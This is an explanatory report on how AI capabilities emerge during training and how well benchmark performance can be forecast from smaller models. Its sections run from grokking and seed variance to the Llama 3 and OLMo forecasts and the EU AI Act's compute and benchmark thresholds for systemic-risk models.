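A test score can also jump long after the underlying ability has started to develop. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested on the rest. The models soon got every training sum right while failing the test. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

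Nanda and colleagues then worked out how one trained network did the sums. It turned each number into an angle, added the two angles and converted the result back into a number, so a sum that went past 113 wrapped around the circle. It used five circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each.

Once they knew the method, they could check how much of it was present earlier in training. For one measure they kept only the part of the output that used the five circles. For another they removed that part and checked how well the model still did on its training sums. Training had three phases:

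| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on test sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The model stores the training answers | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The circle method gradually develops | Still high |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | The stored answers fade | Drops suddenly |

Weight decay drives the last phase, because the circle method needs smaller parameters than a list of memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the models never grokked.

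The network therefore improved steadily for thousands of epochs while its test score stayed flat. But these measures could not have served as a warning, since Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to define them. They also say they cannot predict when such a jump will come. The setting is unusual too, because the models saw the same 3,800 or so sums thousands of times, while pretraining repeats most text a few times at most.

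### Tasks that need several skills

Performance on a task may also improve suddenly because the task needs several skills and the model learns the last one late. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on simple shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. They then asked for small blue triangles, which differed from every training image in at least two of these properties. The model had roughly learned shape and size by the fourth epoch, but most training images were red, and it kept drawing the triangles in red. It suddenly began to draw them correctly at around the 40th epoch.

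Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Averaging the three probabilities instead made progress look smooth. This raises the same dispute over metrics, but here the product is clearly the better score, because an image with any of the three wrong is not what the user asked for.

They also give a simple model of the process. Suppose a task needs n skills, and a model has a probability p of learning each missing skill at each step of training. If it learns the skills independently and never forgets them, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

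P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Skills needed | After 20 steps | After 60 steps | After 100 steps | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 95% | 99% | 14 |
| 10 | 1% | 62% | 94% | 53 |
| 100 | about 0% | 1% | 55% | 97 |

A task with ten times as many skills takes only about 40 more steps. If real training worked like this, many complex abilities would appear fairly close together, soon after the simple skills they depend on. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. In another test, on photographs of faces, most combinations appeared in the expected order, but one appeared early.

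### How small jumps can add up to a smooth loss

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that loss can fall smoothly even if models learn skills suddenly, because the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They assume that prediction depends on separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most useful skills first, and that the share of predictions that need the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a constant.

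Suppose learning a skill lowers the loss from b to a on the predictions that need it. A model with the first n skills still has the higher loss wherever it needs a later one. Adding up the shares of all the later skills gives a total roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so

loss ≈ a + c/n^α

where c is another constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss has the same form as the size term in the scaling law.

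Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from Pythia, a public series of language models. At that value, doubling the number of skills removes about 5.6% of the avoidable loss. The thousandth skill would matter in only about one prediction in 22,000, so learning it would not visibly change the loss curve.

The theory works well on data designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. Each network learned individual puzzles suddenly, but its average loss fell smoothly.

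The evidence from real text is less clear. Across the Pythia models, loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is because most tokens need several skills. They admit that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sudden drops could be noise. They also tried to find the skills by grouping tokens that seemed to use the same parts of a small model. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. These agree within the uncertainty, which was at least 0.2, but this is weak support because many other theories would also fit.

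Later work has kept the theory but questioned its details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory often predicts the effect of model size accurately but underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to explain why repeating text has limited value, since repetition adds no examples of new rare skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden by the average.

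Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report another change that the loss curve does not show. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, in five runs. Partway through training, the average length of the correct words it wrote rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the loss fell smoothly. Hong and Hong argue that the scoring did not produce this change, because their measures are continuous. But a word counted as correct only if every letter was right, and such a rule can make steady progress look abrupt.

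### The role of luck

Studies of scaling usually train one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effects of size and chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small Transformers at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of models that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

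An invented example shows how this could mislead researchers. Suppose a successful model scores 90% and a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%. But researchers who train one model of each size are most likely to see scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and to conclude that the ability appears at the third size.

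Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and replaced part of the last layers with random values. They then trained 80 versions on each mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. When 5% of the data was MMLU, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored almost zero because they didn't give a valid option. At 10%, one cluster of versions stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all versions scored around chance or better. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level at 10%.

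These results challenge both sides of the debate about emergence. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU answers, although people who attribute emergence to scoring would expect a continuous measure to merge them. Ordinary training loss, by contrast, formed a single cluster. A developer therefore could not have used a smoother metric to predict which cluster the next model would fall into.

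The size at which an ability appears depends partly on luck, although there does seem to be a minimum. In the addition task, models with one layer never succeeded, however wide they were. When Zhao and colleagues kept the width fixed and added layers, highly successful models first appeared at three layers. But that minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so one model's failure is weak evidence that others of the same size would fail.

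The MMLU experiment is more informative about answer format than about knowledge, because the models in the lower cluster failed to answer in the required way. The models were also small and only partly retrained. Nobody has trained a frontier model dozens of times, so it is unknown how much luck affects what such models can do.

### Faster progress after 2024

Three kinds of change are easy to confuse in charts of released models. A jump between releases happens when a new model scores well above the trend. A faster trend means that scores rise by more each year than before, which Anthropic tracks with a slope ratio. An abrupt change within a training run happens when one model gains an ability during a small part of its training. An ability that grew steadily during training can still look like a jump to people who see only the finished model.

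Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the following six months, and repeated this as it added newer AI models. This is a stricter test than comparing how well the curves fit past data, because a flexible curve can fit well and still predict badly.

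On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models (which write out long chains of thought before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage and also improved two to three times as fast as the rest. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not trained models for its unusual conditions, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

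The scores of individual models show both effects. In Epoch AI's data to August 2026, the best index score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, raised the record to 136.6 from the 130.0 set 12 weeks earlier. At 6 points a year, the record would have reached only about 131.4, which is below the bottom of o1-mini's 90% confidence interval, 133.0. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by less than one point in June 2026, and its confidence interval was about six points wide.

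It is less clear when the acceleration started and what caused it. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, allowed the trend to change once. It estimated that progress sped up by 90% on the index in April 2024 and by 40% on time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* describes the change in the index as a rise from about 8 to 15 points a year, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

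A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, objects that the faster trend began in about February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and that several non-reasoning models fit it. This is a good reason to doubt that reasoning explains everything. But the exact date is weak evidence, because Ho and colleagues point out that a method with a single break is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual. Developers also started to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so their effects cannot be separated in the data.

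### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

A general index can rise steadily while one ability improves faster than its own past trend. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to resolve the dispute.

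Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so it scored roughly what the trend predicted for November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both were probably ahead of the trend, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

The sceptics' comparisons were partly flawed, because some of their figures came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the older benchmarks were nearly saturated. Newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a much larger difference.

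Most of the fifteen benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on models' ability to find flaws is weaker because no unsaturated public benchmark measures it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

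So Mythos Preview was a jump between releases in exploit development, but possibly not in finding flaws. Neither result shows an abrupt change during training. The April version was much stronger than the early checkpoint, but we can't tell from two measurements whether the ability grew steadily or appeared all at once.

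## Can a model's task performance be forecast before it is trained?

Developers can often forecast a large model's score on a familiar test to within a few percentage points, using small models that together take about 1% as much compute to train. This works best when the small models do better than chance and their scores aren't too noisy. Forecasting an ability that none of the small models has is much harder, and one method has worked only for models trained with up to about four times as much compute as the small ones.

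### The GPT-4 forecast

In a well-known early demonstration, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models' losses on its own code and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). It also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and registered the forecast before training finished. According to Snell, Wallace and colleagues in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), this forecast spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute.

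OpenAI forecast the mean logarithm of the pass rate on part of HumanEval. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaging logarithms gives low pass rates a lot of influence, so pass rates of 1% and 81% average to 9% instead of 41%. The average is undefined if a model never solves one of the problems, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would have been most visible, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report's chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate.

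GPT-4 also reversed a trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

In 2024, Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy on one test, ARC-Challenge, in two steps. According to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Meta first predicted from training compute how much probability the model would give to correct answers, then converted that into accuracy.

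Bhagia and colleagues extended the method to eight tests and two open base models from the OLMo 2 series, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each size had four training lengths, from one to ten times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. The first step uses the same form as the ordinary scaling law:

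task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Task loss is the loss on the correct answer alone, in bits per byte. Each test has its own constants. Training compute can't replace N and D here, because a large model trained on few tokens and a small model trained on many can use the same compute and reach different losses.

The second step converts task loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. For MMLU the fitted curve is

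accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

A task loss of 1.2 gives 30% accuracy, 1.0 gives 36%, 0.8 gives 48% and 0.6 gives 65%. The curve can magnify errors from the first step. Where it is steepest, an error of 0.01 bits per byte shifts the MMLU forecast by 0.9 percentage points. On HellaSwag, which has a steeper curve, the same error shifts the forecast by 2.3 percentage points.

Predicting task loss first, and then accuracy from task loss, makes better use of the small models, because the second step can use about 1,400 checkpoints while the first can use only the 16 finished models. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size (N) and training length (D), the average error was more than 30 points.

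The table shows how many percentage points the two-step forecasts were from the true accuracy. Forecasts in the last column use loss on C4 web text instead of task loss. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

| Test | Questions | 7B model | 13B model | 13B model, from web-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
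| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 2.5 |

Using web-text loss would have avoided the large errors on the two ARC tests but made every other forecast for the 13B model worse. Bhagia and colleagues recommend task loss as the default, partly because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions. But a forecaster can't know which loss will work better on a given test before the large model is trained.

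If a model's loss on a test is noisy, the forecast for that test may be less accurate. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten tests, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7B model. Without WinoGrande, the noisiest test, which they had excluded from their main forecasts, the correlation is only about 0.3, so a steady loss on a test is weak evidence that the forecast will be good.

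The question format also affects whether performance can be forecast before training. In these experiments, a model's answer was the option whose full text had the lowest loss. Evaluators often list the options and ask for a letter instead, and the small models did no better than chance in that format. To forecast MMLU in the lettered format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the first half of the 7B model's training and the first quarter of the 13B model's. The errors were below half a point, but the forecasts required partly training both models first.

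The same ladder worked fairly well for a model with 32 billion parameters, using 0.45% of that model's compute. Errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. The 7B and 13B targets were base models that had not gone through the last stage of pretraining, so these forecasts don't cover post-trained models.

Forecasts based on small models can also be wrong if developers haven't tuned those models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, but with 256 combinations they got an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible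 loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If the smallest models in a ladder are badly tuned, their losses will be too high, and the curve will look steeper than it is.

### Averages and single tests

Averages are usually easier to forecast than single tasks. Lourie and colleagues found a predictable trend in only 39% of the tasks they examined. But averaging can't remove errors that are in the same direction. The ladder forecasts were too low on both ARC tests, so a forecast of their average would still have been about 9 points too low for the 7B model.

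Some forecasters predict benchmark scores directly from training compute, without using the loss. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen fitted S-shaped curves of benchmark score against the logarithm of training compute. This method doesn't require training losses, which many developers don't publish even when they publish scores and enough detail to estimate compute. But compute alone doesn't show how a developer divided it between model size and training data.

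### Two models that agree on the right answer

A model's multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this across five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the score with training compute within a model family. On ARC-Challenge, when the score was the log probability of the correct answer, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% did. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

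Here are two invented models answering a question with four options:

| | Right option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Loss on right option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 nats | Correct |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.92 nats | Wrong |

If the models behaved like this on every question, A would score 100% and B would score 0%, with exactly the same task loss. A longer test wouldn't help, because the difference isn't noise that averages out. A forecaster who knows only the loss on correct answers assumes that the large model will spread the remaining probability much as the small ones did. This is reasonable within a ladder, where all the models share an architecture and training data, but risky when the models come from different developers.

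The obvious remedy is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too. This might be possible, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But among cases where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of this by replacing task loss with a measure that compares the right option with all the listed ones. It predicted accuracy slightly better in the second step, but the complete forecasts got worse. For the 7B model on MMLU, the error rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points. The new measure varies very little, so small errors in predicting it cause large errors in the accuracy forecast. On PIQA, it was 0.69 for a model that was guessing and 0.65 for one with 83% accuracy.

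### Filling gaps and extending a trend

Some impressive results in this field come from the easier problem of filling in missing scores for existing models. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, the researchers collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict a result from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they hid a random tenth of the results, the network's predictions explained more than 95% of the variance, and 94% even on tasks that other researchers had called emergent.

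In this setting the network has usually been trained on results close to the missing one. If the score with two worked examples is missing, the training data probably includes the scores with one and three, along with results from smaller and larger models in the same family. Even a sudden rise is easy to interpolate from results on both sides. A modified form of arithmetic, a standard example of an emergent task, was among the most predictable tasks.

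The researchers then hid all the results of the largest model in a family. The variance explained fell to 70% for GPT-3 and 15% for PaLM, with typical errors of 13 and 27 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One likely reason is that the data still contained models larger than the biggest GPT-3, but none as large as the biggest PaLM. Adding a tenth of that PaLM model's results to the predictor's training data raised the variance explained from 15% to 68%. This could save money when testing a finished model, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to train one.

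Extrapolation is harder because quite different curves can fit the same small models' results. A score that has begun to rise might continue in a straight line, speed up or level off. Using more compute for the small models narrows these possibilities. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the compute for their small models from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B model's, the prediction error on MMLU grew from 1.3% to about 12% of the true score.

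### Abilities that the small models lack

If every available model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues get around this by fine-tuning small models on the task. They treat a model's score as flat until its pretraining loss L falls to some threshold E, and as rising in a straight line after that:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Here B is the flat level and A is the steepness of the rise. Fine-tuning makes the rise begin at a higher loss, so weaker models start to show the ability. More fine-tuning examples move the threshold further. Snell and colleagues repeat the fine-tuning with different numbers of examples, D, and fit the curve

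E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They then extend this curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt, to forecast the threshold for models that have not been fine-tuned on the task.

To test the method, they fitted the curves to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with results from checkpoints of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On MMLU, they could forecast the threshold with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model needed. The reduction was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of judging grammar) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

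A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. That margin is generous, because by the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 3 to 13 billion parameters with a trillion training tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.09 nats. Meeting the criterion would not by itself show that the method works, but many of the forecasts were much closer than required, so it does seem to work.

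Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved its problems, and even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on.

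The method needs enough examples of the task for fine-tuning, and it assumes that a short round of fine-tuning can bring out the ability. Snell and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Choosing training data and reading expert solutions

Developers often need to know only which of two options will turn out better. Magnusson and colleagues built *DataDecide* (2025) to study this for training data. They trained models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. They checked how often results from the small models correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right half the time.

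MMLU and ARC needed much less compute to predict than HellaSwag, and some tests, such as Social IQa, were hard to predict at every model size. This is nearly the reverse of the ladder results, where HellaSwag and Social IQa were easy to predict and ARC was hard. A test's scores can rise steadily with model size and still be a poor guide to which training data is better, for instance if different data collections produce similar scores.

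In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (May 2026) proposed using information that takes less compute to obtain. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict each step of a solution fairly well when given the earlier steps, so the team ran models over solutions written by stronger models and recorded the predictions for each token. They combined ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 measures. One measure is how often the next token in the solution is among the model's five most probable, giving more weight to common tokens.

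That measure did best on the DataDecide models. At about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, it ranked more than 85% of pairs of collections correctly. Matching that accuracy with ordinary test scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because Patel and colleagues tried all 80 measures and reported the best. The target models were also small, with a billion parameters, and the tests were ordinary multiple-choice ones.

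The measures also helped rank 18 finished models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on hard mathematics, science and programming tests. A combination of them, fitted to results on other tests, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. This could replace an expensive test, but only for models that have already been trained.

Patel and colleagues tested forecasting on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 points for the new measures, 5.9 for loss on web text, and 5.5 for an S-curve of the kind Owen used. But the new measures were the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA they were off by 6.9 points, while the S-curve was almost exactly right.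 The experiment also provides little evidence about forecasting from small models to large ones, since every point came from the same model.

### Agentic tasks and dangerous abilities

The evidence for forecasting is strongest for short questions with known answers. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models, but GPT-4 already existed by then. Patel and colleagues did not test agentic tasks, and neither they nor Bhagia and colleagues tested dangerous abilities. Snell and colleagues cite deception and help with biological weapons as reasons to want better forecasts, but their experiments used ordinary academic and programming benchmarks.

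Agentic tasks and dangerous abilities are especially hard to forecast. An agent must recover from its own mistakes, and its success depends on post-training, tools and working time, which the loss of a small base model doesn't reflect. The methods that look most promising for forecasting a dangerous ability need either expert solutions or hundreds of training examples of the harmful task. Few people can write these, and a developer that collected them would have to keep them from leaking.

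Even a good forecast from this research would have limits as a safety measure. An error of 3 points on HellaSwag hardly matters, but a forecast of 4% for a model whose actual chance of completing an attack is 1%, or the reverse, could lead the developer to make the wrong decision. Variation between random seeds adds uncertainty. A forecast for a dangerous ability would therefore need to be a range of probabilities, and developers would have to check many such ranges against real models before anyone could rely on them.

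## Which laws and company policies use these measures to trigger safety duties?

Laws that single out the most capable AI models mostly identify them by training compute. The European Union's AI Act also lets benchmark scores count, but the EU has not settled which benchmarks or what score. An early version of a California bill also included a benchmark test, but legislators removed it. None of these laws uses pretraining loss. Some company policies have come closer to doing so by using effective compute, which depends on a model's performance as well as its training compute, to decide when to run safety tests.

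### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and extra duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". The German magazine article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* lists the extra duties as risk assessment, testing for dangerous abilities, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

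Under Article 51 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, the Commission's online edition), a model falls into the category with heavier duties if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools that include "indicators and benchmarks". Elsewhere the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That total includes all compute used to improve the model before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

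The usual estimate of training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla, a seventeenth of the threshold, and at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. The Austrian regulator estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Llama model.

The number creates a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It then has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

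- the number of parameters, the training compute, and the size or quality of the training data;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use;
- how many businesses and registered end users it has.

The Act refers to benchmarks twice, but neither Article 51 nor the annex names a benchmark or a passing score. A provider can work out a model's training compute before training starts, but it has no comparable way to check whether the model's benchmark results would put the model in the category.

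The same article requires the Commission to update the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when needed to reflect the state of the art. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026 in an internal note, but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and national governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

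The EU amended the AI Act that summer through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) but left the threshold unchanged. It is still 10²⁵ in the Service Desk's text, consolidated on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives no date for a new threshold. There is no sign that the Commission has changed the number since.

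### A proposed benchmark test for the EU

The most detailed plan for filling the gap in Article 51 is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). Outside experts wrote it, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre published it, but it is not the Commission's position. It proposes testing models on a set of benchmarks, combining the results into one score, and comparing that score with a chosen reference model's.

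Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket has six benchmarks. Four consist of questions or short problems: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question), GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval. The other two evaluate agents on a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on a reduced version of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning projects. They suggest that a benchmark should be widely accepted, public, fairly cheap to run (at most about $1,000) and hard enough to leave some room for improvement. They would count a benchmark as saturated once the three best models were within one percentage point of the maximum.

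The combined score is the first principal component, the direction along which models differ most. To calculate it, a regulator would keep a table of many models' results. For each benchmark it would subtract the average score and divide by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. It would then find the first component and use it to set the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues did this for 33 models and the four question benchmarks, and got these weights:

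| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

To get a model's combined score, the regulator would write each benchmark result as a fraction, multiply it by that benchmark's weight, add up the four products and subtract 5.25. A model with average results on all four benchmarks would score zero. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight mainly because models' results on it were the least spread out. Before the adjustment for spread, each benchmark contributed between 23% and 26%.

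As an example, Hobbhahn and colleagues took GPT-4o as the reference model. Its results were 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%, so the formula gives

1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98

or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Any model that scored at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. The table shows where some of the 33 models ended up.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score | Reaches 0.99? |
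|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Yes |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 | No |

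Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold, but the compute rule would select a different set. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well over 10²⁵ FLOP but scores below GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B scores above GPT-4o, but its training took only about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for the 14-billion-parameter version.

The exact weights make little difference. A plain average of the four results puts GPT-4o at 63.8% and selects the same nine models. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplification and think it would lose very little. The choice of reference model matters much more. They call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and suggest that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 models would qualify.

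To save money, they would test models in tiers. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would be tested on GPQA Diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed would go on to the expensive agent tests. These cut-offs are also illustrative, but they work well on the example data. The MMLU-Pro test removes 19 of the 33 models. If failing either of the next two tests is enough to stop, three more drop out, including Llama 3.1 405B. Of the 11 remaining models, nine reach GPT-4o's score, the same nine as before.

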